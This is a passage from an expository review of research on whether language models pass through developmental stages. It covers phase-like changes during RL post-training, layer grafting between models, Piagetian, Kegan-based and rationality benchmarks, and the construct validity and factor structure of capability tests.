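| 5 | 88% | 2% | 54% |
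| 10 | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| 15 | 61% | 39% | 74% |
| 20 | 21% | 79% | 87% |

Accuracy rises quickly as the ordinary approach replaces the bad one, then slows, then rises again as the better approach replaces the ordinary one. Someone reading the solutions would see two phases, even though the rule and the problems stayed the same and the model had both the ordinary and the better approach from the start.

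Some evidence suggests that the weights also change smoothly. Hu and colleagues cite research in which one dominant part of the weight change accounted for almost all of the gain in reasoning and developed linearly during training. If there were an internal stage, measurements like these would have to show a boundary.

### Learning to combine steps in a small grammar

It is hard to tell whether a model's plans have improved when nobody can list the valid ones. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by using an artificial task in which a program can classify every step the model writes.

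The model has to shorten strings of letters according to fixed rules. Suppose one rule turns ae into c and another turns bc into a. The model can shorten bae to bc, and bc to a, in two single steps. It can also skip bc and write a directly after bae. This compressed step, called a "macro contraction", is valid because applying the rules one at a time gives the same result. The model can also apply two independent rules at once, which Abdulsalam and colleagues count separately as a parallel step. Any other shortcut, such as turning bae into d, is invalid.

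Researchers trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random chains of single steps that lengthened or shortened a string. The chains contained no compressed steps, which combine several steps into one. They then used GRPO to train the model on a new task, reducing a long string to the single letter from which a program had built it. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an attempt with an invalid shortcut could still earn it.

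Each attempt could use at most 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, the single steps fit within this limit. Each further level adds one single step beyond the limit, so at difficulty 5 the model has to do without four steps. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the tests went up to level 5.

Early in training, most successful attempts used single steps. Compressed steps began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps became common later. The model found new compressed rules fastest around iteration 10,000, and by the end it was mostly reusing compressed steps from earlier checkpoints.

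This is better evidence of a phase than the planning phrases, because a program could check whether each shortcut was valid. Abdulsalam and colleagues call the change a phase transition, but the crossing at iteration 12,500 does not show that it was sudden, since curves also cross when one slowly overtakes the other. The curve for compressed steps also adds up many shortcuts that the model found at different times. As with average loss in pretraining, the total can look like one general change even if the model learned each shortcut separately.

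The largest gains came late and on the hardest problems, as the earlier ten-step example would predict. If each compressed step saves one single step, and the model finds each compressed step it needs with probability q, it solves a level-5 problem with probability q⁴. This probability is about six in a million when q is 5 percent, and 66 percent when q is 90 percent.

The same calculation helps to interpret the base model's failures. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The base model's failures at those two levels imply an average success rate below about one in 11,000, which is strong evidence that it could practically never produce a complete solution. But a model that found each compressed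 step 5 percent of the time would also nearly always fail a level-5 problem 1,024 times in a row. The result therefore doesn't show that the base model could never take such a step, and Abdulsalam and colleagues describe the base model as supplying weak ingredients that reinforcement learning builds into procedures.

### Why failed attempts and practice data matter

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model trains only on its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning did better at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. Rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

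Their explanation is that GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Whether GRPO makes that step more or less likely depends mainly on the sign of

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

In a group of four attempts with two successes, an invalid shortcut might appear in one success and both failures. Its share of the successes minus its share of the failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning would copy the whole successful attempt, including the shortcut. The formula leaves out parts of the algorithm, so it predicts the direction of change only roughly. Still, it supports the suspicion, from Yuan's experiment with string functions, that learning from failures helped reinforcement learning outperform fine-tuning. Here the two methods used the same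 problems, group size and optimiser, which makes the comparison cleaner.

The later phase also depended on pretraining. When generating the pretraining chains, the researchers multiplied the weight of every shortening step by a number ρ. If a string allowed three lengthening steps and one shortening step, with equal initial weights, the chance of shortening it was 1 in 4 with ρ = 1 and 4 in 7 with ρ = 4. During reinforcement learning, the model never reliably began to use compressed steps when ρ was low, but it used them earlier and more often when ρ was higher.

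A higher ρ makes shortening steps both more common and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers trained another model on chains with about as many shortening steps as the ρ = 2 data, but with fewer in a row. It behaved much like the model with ρ = 1. So the model needed practice at several reductions in a row, even though it never saw them compressed into one. This is strong evidence for the skill account, because how the skills appeared in the data largely determined whether the later phase happened.

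### The same test in a larger model

In the small grammar, a model could memorise that bae becomes a. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B on circuits of logic gates. In these circuits, A ⊕ B means "exactly one of A and B is true", so B ⊕ B is always false and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) simplifies to A. The model could work this out one gate at a time or write A directly. The researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens, taught the model single-gate steps by fine-tuning, and then trained it with GRPO under a limit of 128 tokens.

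The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid compressed step.

| Simplification | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses in new circuits |
|---|---|---:|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
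| X and (Y ⊕ not Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names were different in each circuit, so the model had learned more than fixed strings. It also applied what it had learned to the third simplification, which resembles the first two because part of the expression always has the same value. The last simplification has a different structure, and the model never used it, although a general ability to compress any sequence of logical steps should have helped there too.

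Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included a lot of logic, so reinforcement learning may have drawn out some rules the model had already learned. The rule in the last row is evidence against this being the full explanation, because it appears in many textbooks. As with Yuan's string functions, GRPO may also have partly removed a habit that the earlier fine-tuning had created. In either case, the training did transfer, but only narrowly.

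### Looking inside OLMo during fine-tuning

Abdulsalam and colleagues classified what the models wrote but did not look for changes inside them. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, the study of OLMo 3 7B described earlier, measured internal changes. It covered only supervised fine-tuning, before the model's developers applied reinforcement learning, so its results concern a different kind of post-training.

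They recorded the model's activity at 11 points in each layer as it processed 87 mathematics problems, and measured how similar the activity was at every pair of points. They used these similarities to place each point on a single scale, where points with similar relations to the rest of the model lie close together. A layer's displacement is how far its average position on this scale has moved since the base model. In the six sets of models they compared, displacement was practically uncorrelated with how much the layer's weights had changed.

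The researchers focused on layers 8 to 14 and summarised their progress with a maturity index. If s(ℓ, k) is the displacement of layer ℓ at checkpoint k, and "end" is the last checkpoint, then

maturity = Σ s(ℓ, k) · s(ℓ, end) / Σ s(ℓ, end)²,

with both sums running over the seven layers. With only two layers and final displacements of 2 and 1, a checkpoint with displacements of 1 and 0 would have a maturity of 2/5, or 0.4.

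The index was 0.09 after 1,000 training steps, 0.41 after 2,000 and 0.97 after 12,000, and then stayed near 1. It equals 1 at the end of training by definition, but if the layers had drifted at a steady rate, it would have been at most 0.4 at 12,000 steps, since training continued past 30,000. The region therefore finished forming at a fairly clear point, which makes it a better candidate for a stage than if it had kept drifting. The start of the change is less informative, because it coincided with the developers' switch to new training data.

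Reasoning continued to improve after the region had settled, so something other than this regional pattern must account for the later gains. Between 12,000 steps and the end of fine-tuning, the model's correct answers rose from 63 to 85 out of 120 on AIME 2024 and from 54 to 70 on AIME 2025. Before 12,000 steps, maturity and accuracy rose together, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 on the three sets of problems. But the correlations come from only seven checkpoints, and any two quantities that rise steeply and then slow down will be strongly correlated. On AIME 2025, maturity measured in another group of layers correlated with accuracy almost as strongly as maturity in the chosen region did (0.92 against 0.96).

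### Moving layers between models

The researchers used weight grafting to test whether such a region contributes to reasoning. They took six pairs of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each made up of a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-tuned model with the same architecture. In each pair, they found the group of neighbouring layers whose displacement was largest in the reasoning model and copied all the weights of those layers into the instruction-tuned model, without further training.

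| Problems | Average change in accuracy | Models that got worse |
|---|---:|---|
| The 87 problems used to choose the layers | +3.2 points | None |
| AIME 2024 | +4.2 points | Llama 8B (−1.9), Ministral 14B (−0.6) |
| AIME 2025 | +5.1 points | None |
| 413 other problems from MATH-500 | +1.8 points | Ministral 14B (−1.0) |

The graft's success is surprising because the copied layers had trained alongside different layers. Grafts of the same size that did not overlap the region lowered accuracy on average. Models with the region graft still solved 92 percent of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82 percent for models with grafts elsewhere.

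Solutions also became longer, so the researchers checked whether length alone could explain the gains. They forced the original models to continue by adding "Wait" whenever a model stopped early. On AIME, the region graft beat this forcing in four of the five models. The exception was Llama 8B, whose accuracy stayed near zero. On the 87 problems used to choose the layers, moderate forcing did slightly better than the graft in two models. Longer solutions may explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it.

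The graft transferred only a small part of the reasoning models' advantage. On the 413 other problems, the ordinary version of Qwen 7B scored 83.5 percent without the graft and 85.5 percent with it. The reasoning version scored 93.0 percent, so the graft closed about a fifth of the gap. It closed 17 percent of the gap for Qwen 14B and 10 percent for Llama 8B. Most of the improvement in these models must involve other layers or depend on several parts of the network changing together.

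In OLMo, layers 8 to 14 were not clearly special. The researchers copied these layers from successive checkpoints into the base model, which alone solved about 35 of the 87 problems. It did no better with layers from step 1,000, but solved 47 with layers from step 20,000 and 42 with layers from the end of fine-tuning. However, 10 of the 13 groups of layers tested from the final checkpoint helped, and three of them helped more than layers 8 to 14. The best group, layers 22 to 28, raised the total to 45. This agrees with research that Hu and colleagues describe, in which the gains from reinforcement learning were spread across the whole network.

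Copying six layers from a medical model into its instruction-tuned parent raised the parent's accuracy on medical questions from 63.2 to 69.6 percent, but putting the parent's versions of those layers into the medical model did not lower its accuracy. The layers were enough to pass on some medical ability, but the medical model did not need its own version of them. Repeating this reverse exchange in the reasoning models would show whether they depend on their regions, as a developmental stage requires. The medical result also suggests that the method finds where a model has specialised, whether or not the speciality is reasoning.

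### What would connect the phases to the layers

In the small grammar, the later phase largely combined earlier skills and appeared only after suitable practice, so post-training can have phases without producing a new general ability. In OLMo, a change in internal organisation was concentrated in one part of the model and still took thousands of training steps, so post-training can reorganise a model without a sudden transition. No one has shown that the two findings describe the same process, because the grammar experiment looked only at outputs and the OLMo study did not classify the steps in the model's solutions.

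Researchers could apply both methods to the grammar model, which is small enough to save every few hundred iterations. They could copy groups of layers from iteration 12,500 into the model from iteration 5,000 and count its compressed steps. If a few layers made the earlier model compress many sequences of rules, those layers would probably contain a mechanism for combining steps. If they added only particular shortcuts, such as bae to a, the later phase would look more like the model accumulating skills.

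Another test would be to teach the later model new rules, one step at a time, and see whether it compresses them without practice. If the stage account is right, it should do so almost immediately, even when the new rules have an unfamiliar structure, whereas if the skill account is right, it should need practice with each new kind of combination. Qwen3-4B succeeded with one unpractised simplification and failed completely with another, which fits the skill account better, but two simplifications are too few to settle the question.

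## Tests that place models at stages of reasoning or rationality

The studies described so far follow models through training. Other researchers test finished models with questions based on a theory of human development and use the answers to assign each model a stage or even an age. Researchers also test models for rationality, but most of these tests list the parts of rational thinking without arranging them into stages.

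### What these tests mean by rationality

In these tests, "rationality" can mean making consistent choices, drawing conclusions that follow from the premises, or fitting beliefs to the evidence. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), a test of economic rationality, includes examples of all three.

In their example of consistent choice, people choose between options A and B, and between options C and D. A pays $30 for certain, and B offers an 80 percent chance of $45. C offers a 25 percent chance of $30, and D a 20 percent chance of $45. C and D are A and B with the probabilities divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D, but many people choose A and D.

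To illustrate sound inference, suppose Karen will get good grades if she is smart, and will get into college if she gets good grades. It doesn't follow that she will get into a *good* college if she is smart.

The example about evidence concerns Tom, who scores in 55 percent of his rugby games. He plays lower-ranked teams 27 percent of the time and scores in 79 percent of those games. If we hear only that he scored today, the chance that he was playing a lower-ranked team is

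0.79 × 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.39.

The news should therefore raise our estimate from 27 to 39 percent.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) that a person can be intelligent without being rational. On his account, intelligence tests measure how well people process information once they know what the task is. Rational thinking also requires noticing when a problem needs careful thought, and having learned the right rules, strategies and knowledge for it, which Stanovich calls "mindware".

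In one STEER example, a company has spent $500,000 on a project that should bring in $700,000, but finishing it would cost another $800,000. The subtraction is easy, and the mindware is the rule that money already spent shouldn't affect the decision. Under that rule the company should stop, because finishing would lose a further $100,000. A manager who is good at arithmetic but doesn't apply the rule might continue.

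If rationality depends on mindware, it is partly a collection of learned skills, and a model could learn many of them from economics textbooks. Research on people also gives some reason to doubt that rationality is a single ability. Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022) found evidence of only a weak general factor behind people's scores on tests of cognitive bias, and open-minded thinking and skill with numbers explained most of that factor.

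### A cognitive age from Piaget's stages

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities, each assigned to one of Piaget's four stages. More than 20 people with backgrounds in psychology or AI wrote the questions. One Stage 1 question is whether a ball on a table is still there after someone covers it with a cloth. A Stage 3 question is whether cutting a stone in two changes its total mass.

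This is a Stage 4 question, slightly shortened. Alex is excited, Paul is sad, Mike is crying and Anna is angry. The sad one is a dog, the angry one a swan, the crying one a cat and the excited one a tiger. Swans like cats, cats like tigers, tigers like dogs and dogs like swans. What does Anna like?

The answer to the puzzle is the cat, because Anna is angry, the angry one is the swan, and swans like cats. Solving it takes three lookups, much like the two-hop questions about Ana's teacher, except that the prompt supplies all the facts. GPT-4 picked the right option out of four on almost all of the 250 questions for this ability, so it was very probably following the links and not guessing. But this isn't much evidence that it had reached Piaget's formal operational stage, in which people can also design an unbiased experiment with a pendulum.

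To correct for guessing, Wang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer and −1/(c − 1) for a wrong one, where c is the number of options. A model that guesses at random scores zero on average. They then gave 100 of the questions to people aged 6 to 20. Of the 207 completed questionnaires, they kept 141 and discarded those that people had finished in under ten minutes. Scores rose with age, with a correlation of about 0.7. From 80 percent of these results, they fitted the formula

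age = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₄S₄ + b,

where S₁ to S₄ are a person's average scores on the four stages and the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. On the remaining questionnaires, fewer than 30, the predicted and real ages had a correlation of 0.94.

The same formula gives each model a "cognitive age". The stage scores below are averages, in percent, of the scores Wang and colleagues report for each ability.

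| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Cognitive age |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT 6.7B | 30 | 19 | 15 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 74 | 72 | 59 | 25 | 14.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95 | 88 | 64 | 28 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 93 | 83 | 73 | 20.0 |
| Human adults | 99 | 90 | 94 | 93 | 21.5 |

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are no guide to what current models can do.

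The models' average scores fall from stage to stage, as they should if the stages form a sequence. Scores on individual abilities don't always follow this order. GPT-4 scored 99 percent on the Stage 4 animal puzzles and similar questions, but only 79 percent on two Stage 3 abilities, reversing an operation and finding a general rule. The adults did worst on judging how two statements are related, a Stage 4 ability, and next worst on empathy, a Stage 2 ability. One empathy question asks a person who likes video games to choose a present for a cousin who likes outdoor sports.

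The cognitive age doesn't show these differences because it is a weighted sum, so a good score on one ability can make up for failure on another. OPT 6.7B has a cognitive age of 6.5, although it scored slightly below chance on questions like the one about the covered ball, which a normal six-year-old wouldn't fail.

Training after pretraining seemed to raise a model's age. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 went from 7.3 as a base model to 10.3 after training for conversation. But Wang and colleagues scored base models by which option they made most probable and chat models by the answer they wrote, so the ages aren't strictly comparable. The test method can make a large difference. When the researchers had GPT-2 choose a letter instead of comparing the probabilities it gave the full options, its score on one Stage 1 ability fell from 41 to −7 percent. They also report that the chat version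 of the 70-billion-parameter model far outperformed its base model at every stage, but their full results list identical scores for the two.

They tested whether later abilities depend on earlier ones by "erasing" an ability with a prompt. For example, they told GPT-3.5 Turbo to imagine being a child under two who doesn't yet understand that hidden objects continue to exist. Its scores on more advanced abilities dropped, and they interpret this drop as a dependence like the one in humans. A simpler explanation is that the model was playing a small child, who would also be bad at planning. To show dependence, researchers would have to disable the components the model uses for the earlier ability, as in the circuit experiments.

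### Kegan's stages and the sentences a model writes

Some developmental theories concern how people understand themselves and others more than how well they solve problems. One of these, by the psychologist Robert Kegan, describes five stages.

| Stage | What mainly shapes a person's view |
|---|---|
| 1. Impulsive | Immediate perceptions and impulses |
| 2. Imperial | Their own needs and interests, with rules as obstacles or tools |
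| 3. Socialized | Belonging and the expectations of others |
| 4. Self-authoring | Their own system of values, which they can use to judge outside rules |
| 5. Self-transforming | Several systems of values at once, including the contradictions between them |

The usual assessment is a 60- to 90-minute interview with a trained interviewer. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026) introduced a shorter instrument, the Developmental Sentence Completion Test. It has 20 sentence openings, such as "When a promise is broken..." and "If I am asked to compromise...". A completion about getting something in return might suggest Stage 2, one about saving the friendship Stage 3, and one about the writer's own principles Stage 4. There are no correct answers. A rater reads all 20 completions and assigns one stage, or a transition such as 3/4.

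Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write completions in the voices of 23 characters from the literature on adult development, then asked twelve models to identify each character's stage. Three models, including Gemini, got all 138 sets of answers right. Human raters chose the exact intended stage in only 65 percent of the cases they read, but were never more than half a stage off. The simulated characters were unusually consistent, with nearly every sentence from a character fitting the same stage.

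Real people were harder to place. Three raters with basic training in Kegan's theory read answers from 83 participants. All three gave the same rating to 23 people, and each gave a different rating to eight others. A model's rating matched the human reference rating exactly in 46 percent of cases and was within half a stage in 83 percent.

The researchers then gave the test to 29 models without asking them to play a character, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone rated the answers. Newer models received higher ratings, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at Stage 2, Claude Opus 4 at Stage 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at Stage 5.

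These ratings depend heavily on style. Gemini's explanation for rating GPT-3.5 Turbo at Stage 2 cited its one-word answers, such as "Disappointed" and "Negotiate". But the instructions allow single words and ask for the first thought that comes to mind, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may simply have followed them more literally than other models did. Tuning on human preferences may also have raised the ratings of newer models, since a thoughtful, balanced tone could both please users and resemble Stage 4 or 5.

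The same person can also get different stage ratings depending on who does the rating and what material they use. When participants asked their usual chatbots to rate them from past conversations, the average was 4.15. Human raters who judged the same people's questionnaires gave an average of 3.67. That gap of about half a stage is as large as the average difference between the large and small models in the study.

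Xiao and colleagues treat a stage as a property of the text someone produced for this test. They do not claim to have validated it as the stage of a person, let alone a model. The trend is therefore evidence that newer models write differently, but it doesn't show that their reasoning developed through Kegan's stages. Reaching Stage 5 in Kegan's theory also doesn't require being good at mathematics.

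### Ranking tasks instead of minds

The psychologist Michael Commons avoided some of these problems by ranking the tasks themselves. In his Model of Hierarchical Complexity, mentioned earlier, a higher-order task organises actions from the order below in a non-arbitrary way.

Commons illustrates this with 3 × (4 + 1). Someone can know how to add and multiply without knowing how to coordinate the two. Solving the problem as (3 × 4) + (3 × 1) = 15 requires using both operations according to the distributive law, so it is one order higher than either operation alone. Adding twenty numbers takes longer than adding two, but it is a task of the same order because it only repeats one action.

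The theory ranks tasks by complexity, independently of how anyone performs on them. A person's "stage" is only the rank of the most complex task they completed, and it can be higher in chess than in cooking. Applied to a language model, the theory would let researchers compare tasks from different subjects without making claims about the model's internal organisation.

But the order of a task may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, because a longer task can be much harder without being higher in order. Yuan's string functions could be applied in any sequence, so applying three is arguably no higher in order than applying two, yet the model did much worse on three.

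### STEER's list of rational skills

Raman and colleagues divide economic rationality into 64 elements, from adding numbers to finding an equilibrium in a game, but don't assign models to stages. They have questions for 49 of the elements. GPT-4 Turbo generated 24,500 multiple-choice questions from handwritten templates, and the researchers checked 10 percent by hand.

One example asks which of two jobs has the higher expected salary. Job P pays $75,972 a year. Job Q pays $69,183 with a 55.34 percent chance of a $15,882 bonus, so its expected salary is

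$69,183 + 0.5534 × $15,882 ≈ $77,972.

Q's expected salary is $2,000 higher. A correct answer directly shows that the model picked Q when asked to maximise expected salary, which it would also do half the time by guessing. It doesn't show what the model would choose without that instruction. A person who can't manage on less than $75,000 could reasonably take job P. The benchmark generally treats each extra dollar as equally valuable. Raman and colleagues adopt this convention for simplicity and accept that it won't suit every situation.

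They tested 14 models, all from 2023 or earlier, and no people, so there is no human score for comparison. GPT-4 Turbo did best, answering 64 percent of questions correctly. They also report a score corrected for guessing, where zero means no better than chance. These corrected scores are only rough, because for questions with more than two options, the formula they describe doesn't produce the range of −1 to 1 that they give for it. One model with a corrected score of 0.31 got 62 percent of its answers right, while another with a score of 0.29 got 42 percent.

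STEER's closest equivalent to a sequence of stages is its map of which elements depend on which. In one advanced element, a player rules out dominated strategies (choices that are worse than another whatever the opponent does), checks whether any of the remaining choices have become dominated, and repeats. This requires reading a table of payoffs, working out what another player believes, choosing the best reply to a known move and recognising a dominated strategy. Recognising a dominated strategy in turn requires ranking payoffs consistently.

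Raman and colleagues claim only that the later ideas build on the earlier ones, not that models learn them in that order or reorganise along the way. Even if every model mastered the elements in order, Brainerd's argument would still apply, because the order is built into the tasks.

They use the map to look for elements on which a model does suspiciously better than on their prerequisites. For each element, they take the prerequisites with lower scores and add up the differences. If a model scores 0.6 on an element and 0.4 and 0.8 on its two prerequisites, the total is 0.2. A large total suggests that the model might fail if asked about the advanced task in terms of its parts.

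Models almost always did worse on advanced elements than on their prerequisites. In the exception that Raman and colleagues discuss, every model did better at finding an equilibrium than at crossing out dominated strategies, its immediate prerequisite. They conclude that their equilibrium questions are inadequate. This is sensible, but it assumes that the order is correct, so such results can't count against it. GPT-4 Turbo also scored lower on choosing the best reply (−0.12) than on crossing out dominated strategies (0.07), which is supposed to require that skill. Both scores are close to guessing, so this reversal may be noise.

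The results here also depended on elicitation, meaning how researchers asked the questions. When they had GPT-4 Turbo explain its reasoning, its corrected score for avoiding the inconsistency with the $30 and $45 options rose from 0.08 to 0.51.

In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to economic decisions that don't involve outguessing other people. They divided this area into 58 elements, generated fresh questions to reduce the risk that models had seen them before, and tested 27 models with both multiple-choice and free-text answers. The models had trouble generalising when the type of question, the answer format or the wording changed. If a model can choose the right option but can't produce the answer itself, it is too strong to say that the model has the element.

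### Averaging over six domains

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, collected a wider range of tests, with questionnaires, puzzles and games from six domains: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behaviour. They distinguish theoretical rationality, which concerns beliefs, from practical rationality, which concerns decisions. They tested 20 models from 2022 to 2024, along with a few early reasoning models, and compared the models' results with published results for people.

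Some items have a correct answer. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the model must work out when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles on the last day, though 24 is a tempting answer. On other items, the model describes itself, for example by rating how strongly it agrees that "I frequently examine my feelings". A model that agrees strongly gets a higher rationality score, whether or not the statement describes anything the model does.

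The scoring also rewards different behaviour in different games. In the prisoner's dilemma that Zhou and colleagues use, two players get 40 points each if they cooperate and 25 each if they both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50. In a single round, defecting is the optimal strategy in game theory, so it counts as rational. When the game repeats indefinitely, cooperation can be an equilibrium, and players score higher for earning more. A model that always cooperates would look irrational in the game theory domain and highly rational in the group behaviour domain.

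The results fit this pattern. Most models scored below people in game theory, and almost all scored above them in the cooperation and coordination games. Zhou and colleagues suggest that strategic games are too complex for most models. This may be true, but a general tendency to cooperate could explain part of both results.

An overall average makes such differences even harder to interpret. In cognitive science, people averaged 0.58, DeepSeek V3 0.79 and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, 0.75. The average gives equal weight to 17 scales, and two of them account for about four-fifths of the gap between the models. One scores the models' descriptions of how much they rely on analytical thinking, and the other scores their choices about whether to avoid decisions they might regret. The two models did nearly equally well on the reasoning problems, so the gap is little evidence that training a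 model to reason makes it less rational.

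## Whether these tests measure a capability or list learned skills

A stage-based test uses a model's answers to particular questions to support a claim about how the model thinks in general. CogLM, for example, converts multiple-choice answers into a cognitive age. Whether this inference is justified depends on what else could have produced the same answers.

### The inventory argument

One serious doubt about these tests is that a high score might only mean that a model has learned many separate skills. The argument has three steps:

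1. A model can pass each type of question on the test using a skill it learned separately.
2. Models meet such questions, or similar ones, in training.
3. So a model could pass without the general organisation that the stage is supposed to name, and a pass is weak evidence of that organisation.

CogLM covers ten abilities, and a model could well have learned a separate skill for each. This explanation becomes less plausible as a test uses more combinations. Twenty operations can form 8,000 chains of three if repeats are allowed. A model that gets nearly all of these right has almost certainly learned the operations and some way of chaining them, rather than each chain separately.

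Whether a model has trained on problems similar to a test's depends on what counts as similar. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, searched the training data of OLMo 2 for the 192 short stories in a test of false beliefs and ruled out that the data contained them. But the stories closely follow a famous format from psychology, so the model had probably met others of the same kind. That is weaker evidence against a general capability than exact copies would be, since people also solve new problems partly by their resemblance to old ones.

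The best reply to the argument is that a broad set of learned skills can itself be a capability. Someone who has memorised the hundred sums of two single digits and learned how to carry can add any two whole numbers, however long. It would be strange to deny that they can add, even though they may have learned each part separately. If a model can combine its skills this freely, it has a general ability that should also show on tasks it never trained on.

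This reply supports claims about capabilities but not claims about stages, because a model could, without any internal reorganisation, accumulate skills that combine freely. The reply also depends on the skills combining, which isn't guaranteed. After training on single string functions alone, Yuan's model still failed on most pairs of functions.

### What construct validity requires

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they can't observe attributes such as reasoning ability directly. They call such an attribute a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955.

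*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses mathematics benchmarks to explain the two main kinds of evidence for construct validity. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs. If MATH scores predict history trivia scores as well as they predict FrontierMath scores, there is no evidence of a specifically mathematical capability. Both tests might measure some general ability to do well on benchmarks.

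A stage test would have convergent evidence if very different tasks from the same stage ranked models similarly. For example, a model that solves puzzles about which animal likes which should also tend to design a fair experiment with a pendulum. Piaget's concrete operational stage did badly by this standard.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down the web of expected relations, called a nomological network, before they write the test. In his example, reasoning includes continuing sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and drawing conclusions from premises. Reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers then build a benchmark for each task, combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and check whether the correlations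 across many models match the network.

If the benchmark results don't match the theory, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, which conflicts with the human pattern. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, which is reasonable because benchmark design is still immature. But his network comes from a theory of human abilities. A model that can reread its whole prompt may need working memory much less than a person does, so the network might be wrong rather than the benchmark.

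Freiesleben prefers this approach to that of the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who considers a test valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for language models, because researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. He therefore treats matching correlations as partial justification for using words like "reasoning".

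His standard seems right for claims about capabilities, which mainly serve to predict what a model will do, but it is too weak for claims about stages. Anyone who says that a model has reached a new stage is claiming that something changed inside it and caused the new behaviour. They therefore have to show that this happened, as Borsboom requires, even if they reject his general theory.

### What a common factor shows

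Researchers can also look for shared causes behind many benchmarks at once. The usual method is factor analysis, which assumes that a model's scores come from a few hidden quantities plus error:

x = Lf + e.

Here x lists the model's benchmark scores, f lists its values on the hidden factors, and L shows how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. The error e covers anything specific to one benchmark, such as a confusing answer format.

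Kearns describes the best-known result, from Ilić and Gignac (2024). They started with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates and other redundant models, which left 591. Scores on the benchmarks correlated strongly, at 0.73 on average, and a single factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac had hoped to separate abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, as theories of human intelligence do, but no acceptable statistical model of the data separated them.

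A factor shared across test scores could reflect ability or achievement. A student may do well in every subject because they are quick to work out new problems, or because they have studied every subject for longer. A single set of exam results isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

A common factor could arise from achievement alone. Suppose three models have learned 20, 50 and 80 percent of all the skills that benchmarks test, because they had different amounts of training. One benchmark tests a hundred chemistry skills and another tests a hundred grammar skills. The models would score about 20, 50 and 80 percent on both, so the benchmarks would correlate almost perfectly, even though they have no skill in common and no internal mechanism links them.

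Model size could be the shared cause. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size, and adds size to the equation as a cause of the hidden capabilities. He reports that, across 4,395 models and 19 kinds of task, this removes the dominant factor and predicts scores on left-out tasks better than an existing method based on scaling laws. But size explained only 25 percent of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor. Some of the rest may come from the amount and quality of training, which the number of parameters doesn't measure.

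Controlling for model size also doesn't settle whether these tests measure a capability or a list of learned skills. Larger models might do better at everything because they store more skills, or because only larger models develop some mechanism that many tasks share. Controlling for size would remove both effects.

In a newer study, *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found more factors, eight in all, with labels such as "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". Tasks that looked alike often fell under different factors, as graduate-level science questions and trivia questions did. Symbolic mathematics shared a factor with a summarising task, perhaps because both reward exactness. A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to what it has in common with other benchmarks.

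This doesn't refute the single factor, because Maimon and colleagues used a method that treats the factors as uncorrelated. If one general ability influenced every task, the method would spread its effect over several factors instead of showing it as a correlation between them. Sixty models is also a small sample for 44 tasks. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number of factors, and they use "skill" only as a label for a pattern in the scores.

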